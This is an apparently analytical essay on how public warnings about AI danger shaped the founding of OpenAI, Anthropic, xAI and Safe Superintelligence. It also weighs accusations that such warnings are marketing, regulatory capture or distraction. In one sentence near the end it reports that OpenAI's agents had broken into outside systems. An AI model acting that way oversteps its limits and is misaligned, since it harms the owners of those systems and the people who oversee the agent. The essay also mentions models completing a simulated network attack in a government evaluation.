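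Hassabis linked to a blog post that made the argument in more detail, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). The post began with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, which imagined atomic bombs, and asked readers to suppose that elites in the following years had started thinking seriously about such weapons. Sutskever summarised the post's objection for his colleagues within the hour, writing that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe system.

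Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI's leaders therefore understood this warning and accepted much of it, although it came from the man they trusted least. They did not change what they were doing. In March 2016 Brockman was still preparing to tell *Wired* that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, although he acknowledged that OpenAI might later withhold a dangerous technology. OpenAI eventually stopped publishing its most advanced models, but by then it also had products to protect. Hassabis had an interest in the matter too, because openness was helping OpenAI hire researchers DeepMind wanted to keep.

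### Would Musk and Altman have built it anyway?

It is much harder to say what the founders would have done if nobody had warned them. Musk's money and influence mattered a great deal at the start. In February 2016 he agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, more than half of the budget. Altman agreed to give $10 million a year, and others $5 million. OPB reports that Musk gave about $38 million in all. He also helped to recruit Sutskever, and according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he said in pre-trial testimony that this ended his friendship with Page.

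A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* concludes that OpenAI would not have launched without Musk, who acted because he feared Page would control a successful AGI, and that the launch greatly intensified the race. Another, on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, suspects that without the worry about Page, Musk would have found some other fault in his competitors, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else.

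The first argument is convincing about Musk's importance, but its evidence for his motive is his own later account. The second fits his behaviour after 2018, when he turned to Tesla and then founded a new lab, but it could explain almost anything an ambitious person does. It also doesn't explain why these men thought AI was the most important thing. Many rich people in 2015 didn't think so, and the belief that machines might soon outthink humanity had reached Silicon Valley largely through people who were worried about it.

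Public warnings were only one influence on OpenAI's founders, however. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, writes that Musk became worried about AI in 2012 after talking to Hassabis, two years before Bostrom's book came out. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to OpenAI's founding, but none of the 2015 emails in the compilation mentions Yudkowsky. Altman's remark is also weak evidence about a decision made more than seven years earlier, because he was needling a critic when he wrote it.

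The warnings probably helped persuade two wealthy and well-connected men in 2015 that AGI was worth their attention, and the warnings clearly influenced OpenAI's legal form. Distrust of Google better explains why the men responded by building a lab. Musk could have just kept funding safety research, as he did that year when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.

The institute later brought many of the competitors together. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes a private meeting at Asilomar, in California, attended by Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab. They had all heard the same warnings, and none of the labs stopped developing AI. LeCun thought such fears far-fetched and Musk thought them urgent, but both backed research into more capable AI.

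### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

The founders of later labs had less need for warnings to learn what AI could do. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, and several had studied AI safety for years. They left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction and started Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, so people worried about AI again helped fund a new company building it.

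Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He says Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and use Google's lead to make it safe. In his account, Musk, Altman and Sutskever did not trust Hassabis with that power, so they created OpenAI, and some of its staff later left to form Anthropic. Kokotajlo did not found either company. His account of OpenAI fits the emails, but no lawsuit has exposed Anthropic's founding correspondence in the same way, and its founders' later explanations also serve to distinguish the company from a competitor.

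Belief in the danger very probably affected the founders' decision to leave OpenAI, since they said they left over how to build AI responsibly. Without that belief, most of them might well have stayed and built similar models there. The split may therefore have added a competitor without adding many researchers to the field, at least at first. Whether it sped up AI progress depends on whether competition made the two companies move faster than a single company would have.

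xAI's founder had been giving warnings himself for almost a decade. Musk started the company in March 2023, according to OpenAI, the same month in which he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. In July he explained that AGI seemed certain to happen, so he could be either a spectator or a participant, and that spectators could do little to influence the outcome. He also did not want "a unipolar world" in which one company dominated AI. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, reports these remarks. They are close to Altman's argument of May 2015, except that OpenAI now occupied Google's place in it.

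Musk had other reasons to found xAI. In October 2022 he had complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", since he had provided most of its early money. By the time he founded xAI, ChatGPT had shown that large language models could attract a huge audience, and xAI was a for-profit company, as he acknowledged at the trial. He had wanted a lab under his own control since 2017 and had tried to build AI at Tesla, so he would quite likely have started something similar without any new warning.

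Sutskever is the founder most likely to have been driven by fear of the technology itself. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though Altman returned within days. Sutskever left in May 2024 to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence, according to The Decoder. The company, Safe Superintelligence, said it would release no other product first, so that commercial pressure would not affect its safety work.

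Giving up revenue was a costly signal, but investors soon valued the company in the billions, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked. Sutskever had wanted to build AGI since at least 2015, and in 2017 he was the one who set out how OpenAI could get there. He would almost certainly have kept building AI without his fears, but they affected where he did it and what he promised not to sell along the way.

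### Deep learning, money and talent

The main rival explanation is that people founded the labs because AI had begun to work. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple calculations. Google bought their company in 2013. Facebook opened its AI lab the same year, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. All of this happened before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

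Microsoft was interested for the same reason. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified before the trial that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. He said Microsoft was watching DeepMind because deep neural networks promised breakthroughs in fields such as language translation, and it wanted a share of them. He does not mention any warning in the testimony, which PC Gamer quotes.

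Companies were bidding heavily for the few people who could do this work. A list that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016 shows one researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in stock, and another with a verbal offer of about $1.25 million. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

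OpenAI was paying less than its competitors, and the warnings may have helped it recruit. In its draft announcement, it admitted that the pay was low and hoped that its goal and structure would matter more to the best researchers. Altman reported staff joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman later called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. A lab that promised to protect humanity could hire people it could not otherwise have afforded. Money and talent explain why so many organisations wanted to build AI, but not why Sutskever left Google for a small non-profit.

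But belief in the mission did not bring in enough money for computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware, far more than OpenAI's donors were giving. Six months later Brockman told Musk that potential backers had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". By March 2018, according to Zilis, four or five large companies were interested in investing for a return capped at fifty times their money, apparently just to get access to the work.

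OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019 and took money from Microsoft soon afterwards. Altman told Musk in 2020 that there was no way to compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars. The founders also considered personal gain. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes a note from August 2017, apparently by Brockman, about what it would take for him to reach $1 billion.

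The two explanations therefore fit different periods. Fear and distrust largely explain who founded OpenAI and why it began as a non-profit, but its growth into a major lab depended more on results that attracted investors. Google, Facebook and Microsoft would have had strong reasons to develop similar systems even without OpenAI, though they might have done so more slowly and without openly aiming at AGI.

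### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is a clear example of a company moving faster because of a rival. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was trying to speed up the approval of AI products. A company presentation seen by reporters described a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", that pressed fairness and ethics staff to approve technology more quickly. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Altman said that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase" and called the change, which had taken six weeks, disappointing.

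The four evidence questions are much easier to answer for Google's response to ChatGPT. Google knew of ChatGPT and saw that a chatbot could threaten its search business, which earned most of its money. It changed its review process within weeks. Google would no doubt have released a chatbot eventually, since it had already built a language model called LaMDA, which it had been cautious about opening to the public. But the timing makes it very likely that ChatGPT brought the release forward.

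Warnings from inside Google had no comparable effect. In January 2023 Hassabis told *Time* magazine that AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he urged competitors to be more careful. At about the same time, his parent company was loosening its controls. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public on 21 March, a day before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause, so the launch cannot have been a reaction to the letter.

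Google also learned more from ChatGPT than it could have from any warning. Its engineers could use the product and see how good it was, and its executives could see how quickly people adopted it. If fear of AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, then the warnings of 2014 contributed to ChatGPT and, through it, to Google's haste. But Google was responding to the product, and would have hurried just as much if Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI purely to make money.

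## Warnings dismissed as marketing, regulatory capture or distraction

Rivals that reply to a public warning often question the sender's motives instead of addressing the danger. Since 2019, competitors, investors, officials and academics have accused AI companies of warning about AI to sell it, to obtain rules that shut out smaller firms, or to distract from harms the companies already cause. Each motive should lead a company to behave differently, so its conduct can help show which accusation, if any, is right.

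### Three motives and what they predict

The marketing accusation is that a company calls its product dangerous because customers and investors take danger as a sign of power. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) describes the reasoning that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. A company with this motive would be expected to warn when it is selling a model or its own shares, and to stop when warnings start to cost it money.

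The regulatory capture accusation is that a company uses fear to get rules that suit it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the theory to the economist George Stigler, who wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry", and argues that technology companies can "convert public fears into private moats". Even a well-meant rule can favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with annual sales of $20 billion and 20% from one with sales of $50 million. A company seeking capture is therefore likely to lobby for licences and expensive standards, and to resist exemptions for small firms.

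Critics who call the warnings a distraction say they draw attention away from present harms and toward distant ones. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, makes a version of this argument, linking current priorities in AI safety to company-led initiatives. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, adds that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts blame from a company's choices to its machine. If the distraction claim is right, hearing the warnings should make people less concerned about present harms.

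| Accusation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Warnings cluster around launches and share sales, and buyers respond to them | The company keeps warning when this costs it sales or investment |
| Regulatory capture | The company lobbies for rules that weigh most on smaller firms | It opposes such rules, or backs rules that exempt small firms |
| Distraction | People who hear the warnings worry less about present harms | Their concern about present harms holds steady or grows |

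Critics often accuse AI companies of using warnings for marketing, regulatory capture and distraction all at once. A company would find it awkward to pursue all three aims together, because the fear that may lead customers to buy its product may also lead a government to ban it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. According to Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, bootleggers favoured the ban because legal alcohol competed with their moonshine, while Baptists favoured it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the law passed, but the Baptists gave legislators a respectable reason to vote for it.

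Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote the original article in 1983. He thought the pattern was very old. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* he gave the example of London's weavers, who obtained relief from competition through a clause in Magna Carta about cloth woven in the realm. By 1999 he had concluded that lasting social regulation "evolves when it is demanded by both of two distinctly different groups" (quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview*, 2014).

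The theory explains how a rule wins support, but it doesn't show whether the moral case for the rule is correct, since alcohol harmed people no matter who profited from the ban. Finding a company that would gain from AI regulation also doesn't show whether the other people calling for it are sincere. Commercial and moral motives can also exist in the same company or the same executive.

The terms of a rule reveal more about its supporters' motives. Bootleggers wanted the state to ban legal liquor sales on Sundays while people kept drinking. A licence that established AI companies could easily obtain would work similarly, removing competitors without reducing demand. A freeze on the most advanced models would hurt the leading companies more than start-ups, so a leading company trying to protect its market would have little reason to support one.

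### GPT-2 and its replicas

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. Anima Anandkumar, a researcher at Caltech and the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. Her objection was partly scientific, though Nvidia also benefited when more people trained large models.

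OpenAI released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then other people had built replicas. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced one in June but, after discussions with OpenAI, decided not to publish it. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs and estimated that anyone could repeat the work for about $50,000 in cloud computing.

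The replicas showed that OpenAI could delay access to a model like GPT-2 by only a few months, and the lack of visible harm made its original caution look excessive. OpenAI had no commercial language model to promote in 2019, and it gave GPT-2 away, but it was looking for investors. It set up its capped-profit company in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, so a reputation for building alarmingly powerful systems could have been useful.

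Some evidence suggests that the caution was sincere. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei, then a leader of OpenAI's research, constantly insisted within the company that its work was too dangerous to release. Someone who argues this with colleagues, and often loses, probably believes it. Amodei may still have been wrong about GPT-2, and competitors who remember the episode have a reason to discount his later warnings even if they think he is honest.

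### The pause letter and the fight over open models

Musk signed the pause letter of March 2023 in the same month that he founded xAI. The letter called for a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a new company with no model could have spent those months hiring researchers, buying chips and training up to that level while OpenAI waited. Signing would therefore not have put Musk at a disadvantage, whether he was afraid of AI or wanted to catch up with OpenAI, and a rival could learn little about his motives from his signature.

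He had been warning about AI since 2014, so he probably believed it was dangerous and also saw an advantage in the pause. Competitive advantage is a less likely motive for the other signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, and thousands of others without a competing lab. None of the leading labs announced a pause, and Serazio notes that the industry went on to attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

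Within days, some academics called the letter a distraction. The letter had cited a paper on the risks of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who replied that the letter ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They had no competing product, but they had spent years trying to get regulators to notice these harms, so they were competing with the letter's organisers for attention.

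The dispute then turned to regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, though he said he did not want to slow start-ups or open-source developers. In June the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's theory against such proposals. He wrote that people who sincerely feared AI were the Baptists, and that chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel were the bootleggers.

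Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were creating fear of human extinction. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July. Ng ran a fund that created AI start-ups, and Andreessen's firm invested in them. Strict licensing could have harmed all three men's business interests, so Yandle's theory gives as much reason to suspect them as to suspect the people they accused.

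Geoffrey Hinton, another inventor of deep learning, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a conspiracy by big technology companies. His departure was good evidence that he was sincere. But Ng's accusation could be true even if Hinton was sincere, because in Yandle's story the bootleggers benefit from the Baptists' sincere beliefs.

### What the companies lobbied for

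Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, revived the accusation in June 2025. He told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and claimed Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. The two also had a commercial dispute, since Amodei was campaigning for tighter export controls on the chips Nvidia sells.

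In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to an essay in which Jack Clark of Anthropic described his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the administration he served wanted to stop states from regulating AI. His accusation is still useful because it is specific enough to compare with the positions that companies took on particular laws.

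*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* notes that the heads of Google and OpenAI called for regulation, but that Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the European Union to regulate firms that build on AI models rather than those that make them. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had also asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high risk. A company seeking regulatory capture might well try to shift costs to its customers in this way, but the lobbying is also consistent with a company supporting regulation only in general terms.

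The clearest comparison is California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill on safety testing. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted almost all start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that would have weakened enforcement before any harm occurred. After the legislature made some of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

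The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, but their companies fought one of the first American bills to address the danger directly. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to obtain regulation by frightening people. It fits better with executives endorsing a warning that commits them to nothing while lobbying against binding rules. The companies may also have had sincere objections to this particular bill. OpenAI, for example, argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

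The accusation of capture applies best to Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, a later California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In the example of a rule costing $10 million a year, a company covered by the law would pay at most 2% of its revenue, and the start-up with sales of $50 million would pay nothing. A company that wanted to crush start-ups is unlikely to have chosen this exemption, but Anthropic might still have hoped for rules based on safety practices it had already adopted.

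Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's estimate that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, that would be $10–20 million, too little to keep a serious competitor out. The estimate does not refute the objections to Altman's 2023 proposal, because a licence that officials could refuse would be a much bigger obstacle.

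Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent. This could happen without any company planning it, if governments decided that only a few trusted firms should handle dangerous systems. Critics can therefore oppose a rule on these grounds without proving anything about its proposers' motives.

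Governments may also restrict the company that warned them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that the company said it believed there had been a misunderstanding, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

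*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) presents the order as a case of the company's warnings backfiring. That goes beyond the evidence, since officials could test the models themselves and had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. But the order shows why frightening a government is a risky way to seek favourable rules.

### The Mythos dispute

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations, including launch partners Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic gave participants $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security work.

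Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest competitor, called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast that month. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, says he is about to drop it, and offers to sell his chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that fear was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people, which added a charge of capture to the charge of marketing. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

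His comparison left out the fact that Anthropic was giving away the $100 million in credits. But free credits are also a common way to win customers, and a restricted launch with famous partners would attract attention for any product. Outsiders could still check whether the model was as capable as Anthropic said.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No earlier model had completed the attack. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later did so in two of ten, a difference too small to rank the models. The test confirmed that Anthropic had described a real and new ability, but it did not establish how much damage criminals would do with the model or whether withholding it was the right response.

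On 7 May OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as more open, because it also sold the public a version of GPT-5.5 with stricter safeguards, while Anthropic had given access to only about 40 organisations. But both companies now restricted their most permissive cyber tools. OpenAI had adopted part of the practice Altman had mocked, which suggests that it took the danger seriously, thought restricted access was good marketing, or both.

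Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. Critics could take this as proof that the danger had been exaggerated. Anthropic could reply that it had used the intervening weeks to improve safeguards and let defenders repair their software. A company that delays a release gives up sales while a competitor catches up, but the cost is small if it does not yet have enough computing power to serve everyone.

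### Warnings on the way to the stock market

Suspicion grew as Anthropic and OpenAI approached stock market listings, though commentators had looked for commercial timing earlier in the year. Quartz said the argument in Amodei's January essay on the risks of powerful AI might be sincere, but called its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. This is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because Anthropic updates its products so often that almost anything it publishes will appear close to a launch.

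A commercial that Anthropic released in July 2026 is better evidence. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that it was about asking "hard questions" and implied AI could kill everyone. Companies make commercials to improve their standing with customers, so some people at Anthropic must have thought that talk of danger would help, or at least do no harm. Other advertisers have mostly chosen different themes, such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which Serazio found in a study of more than seventy recent AI commercials. More companies would presumably mention extinction if it were an effective way to sell software.

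On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and said this was "not a marketing stunt". Two days later Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that the industry was talking about cybersecurity because it was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). His argument explains a company's publicity better than Coxon's resignation, since Coxon had no product to launch and, according to Alexander, probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars.

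Huang has a financial interest too, since he sells more chips if AI grows with fewer restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist about technology. The people Huang accuses may likewise be both self-interested and sincere.

Later in September Huang said on CBS that people predicting the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he admitted he did not know what they were. He also claimed that the companies wanted relief from existing laws, not more regulation. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes no example of such a law. Competitors that agree to restrict their output can break antitrust law, so a joint slowdown might need an exemption. But Huang's claim is nearly the reverse of Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wanted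 too many new rules.

Musk dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy op", but within days he agreed with Amodei's 11 September call for a slowdown (Specht, 2026, *Who owns the AI alarm?*). Altman, who had called Anthropic's caution marketing in April, agreed with Amodei within hours. Their earlier dismissals were evidently poor guides to what they would say once circumstances changed, and possibly to what they believed at the time.

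Specht also reports how markets reacted. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows chip companies, fell more than 5% in one session. Nvidia lost 3%, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank lost more than 10%. Investors sold, perhaps because they expected a slowdown to reduce spending on chips. A simple version of the marketing theory predicts the opposite, that investors would pay more for AI after hearing how powerful it is.

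We can learn less from the falls about the companies that gave the warning, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, is the nearest substitute, but it also controls the chip designer Arm. The falls also cover only a single session, when other news may have affected the market. They are evidence against the claim that frightening forecasts reliably raise the industry's value, but they don't show whether Anthropic gained a reputation for caution at its suppliers' expense.

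Specht raises that possibility, noting that Amodei's essay appeared days before Anthropic's expected listing and while the company was reportedly seeking a major investment from Nvidia, though the essay would have been a strange way to attract that investment. OpenAI put off its own listing that year, citing safety. The delay would be a costly signal if OpenAI could otherwise have sold its shares at a good price, but much less costly if nervous markets had already made that unlikely.

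In the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), analysts and former government evaluators say the two companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Asked about their motives, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's answer is stronger because the company gave something up by pausing, but it also had other reasons to pause, since its agents had broken into outside systems.

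Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation that the warnings were a "psyop" because they wanted AI to stay unregulated. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups were also spreading the warnings and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Money on both sides makes it harder to infer anything from how often an accusation appears online.

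### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

The distraction accusation returned in September 2026. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press (AP) that people were talking about existential risk while giving less priority to existing dangers, such as military AI systems that kill people. The AP report also mentions mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres as subjects that companies might prefer to avoid.

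Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that Huang also used the word "distraction", applying it to existential fears, which he said had no basis in science. He had told CBS that companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification instead of scaring people. His complaint differs from Shoker's, since Shoker wants more scrutiny of what AI companies and their customers do now, while Huang opposes new laws made specifically for AI.

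Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in experiments they published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but did not make them worry less about immediate harms. Throughout, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

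This is the best available evidence that warnings about AI danger do not distract the public. It does not show whether they distract legislatures, which have limited time and staff, or newspapers with room for only one story about AI. It also does not show why companies talk about extinction, since a company could try to distract people and fail.

The study did not measure whether people trust a warning less when it comes from an AI company. Researchers could test this by repeating the design of the Gorbachev survey, with the same warning attributed to Amodei, to an academic and to a former employee. If company warnings were persuasive advertising, people should rate the product as more powerful after reading Amodei's version. People who recognized his warning as advertising should instead discount it and believe the academic's.

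### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2015 post on open AI that Hassabis sent to Musk, replied to the accusations that the warnings are marketing, regulatory capture or a distraction. He called them clearly false, arguing that experts without company ties are just as worried as those with them, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

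For experts' views, he relied on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. A sales campaign by two or three companies is very hard to accept as the explanation for such widespread concern.

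The survey supports a slightly weaker claim than Alexander's. To show that unaffiliated experts are *just as* worried, he would have to compare their answers with those of company researchers, but he gives only the overall figures. People who care about the danger may also have been more willing to respond. His individual examples have different strengths. Bengio had remained an academic, whereas Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before leaving to give his warning. Alexander mentions LeCun as the exception among the three pioneers of deep learning. LeCun says he is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

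Former employees provide some of the best evidence that warnings are sincere, because speaking out could cost them money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. An opportunist would be much less likely to take that risk, so his refusal meets Spence's condition for a costly signal. It shows that Kokotajlo was sincere, but not that Altman or Amodei are.

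The leaders' past statements bear directly on these dismissals. Amodei took part in a long discussion about superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when OpenAI did not exist and he did not work in the technology industry. On a 2017 podcast, he said he was worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

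Amodei's worry therefore predates Anthropic's revenue and his own shares in it, and he pursued it in private meetings that brought him no publicity. That makes it very unlikely that he invented the danger to sell Claude. But Alexander's evidence is about where the belief came from, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic publishes a warning on a given day, puts one in a commercial or prefers a particular law. Commercial interests could affect all these choices without changing what Amodei believes.

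The other leaders' records are less consistent. Altman warned about superhuman AI in 2015, called for licensing in 2023, later argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, and began warning again in 2026. His fear seems real, given his early statements, but his changes of position suggest that business conditions affect how much he says about it.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that insiders such as Coxon are sincere but does not think their sincerity is a reason to believe them. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the same intellectual community, the Rationalists. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. His objection has less force against the conference survey, which covered a much wider group.

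Events in 2026 partly support Alexander's claim that the plots would be foolish. In June a government order led Anthropic to cut off all its customers from its best models, and in September the company's call for a slowdown hurt its suppliers' shares. Serazio describes AI as deeply unpopular, which makes fear a doubtful way to persuade people to use it. His argument is weakest where a warning does the sender little harm and benefits it at once, as when Anthropic announced that a new model was too powerful for general release. Companies also sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and they can profit from a warning that nobody planned as a strategy.

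In June 2026, Amodei responded to people who dismissed his predictions about jobs as marketing. He said that he discussed possible remedies in every interview and that social media reduced his remarks to three-second clips. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no doom is coming" but that people should see the problem coming. Offering remedies makes a warning more useful, but it doesn't rule out self-interest if some of the remedies would help the speaker's company.

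Serazio argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". The evidence from Anthropic fits this view better than the idea that its warnings are either a plot or purely disinterested. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the campaign group Fight for the Future, urged Congress to listen to independent experts and to regulate AI without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies.

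A competitor may care less about whether a warning is sincere than about what the sender does next. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander argued that if a global pause proves impossible, companies that care about safety should get as far ahead as possible and use their lead for safety research at the last moment. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic plan to dominate AI, since under both plans people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to stay ahead of the bad side.

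## How Chinese officials, scholars and companies have read Western warnings

American critics of a warning about AI usually distrust the company that issued it. Chinese critics often distrust the American government too, because it restricts China's access to advanced chips. But Chinese opinion is divided, and several of the country's leading computer scientists have described AI as a danger to human survival.

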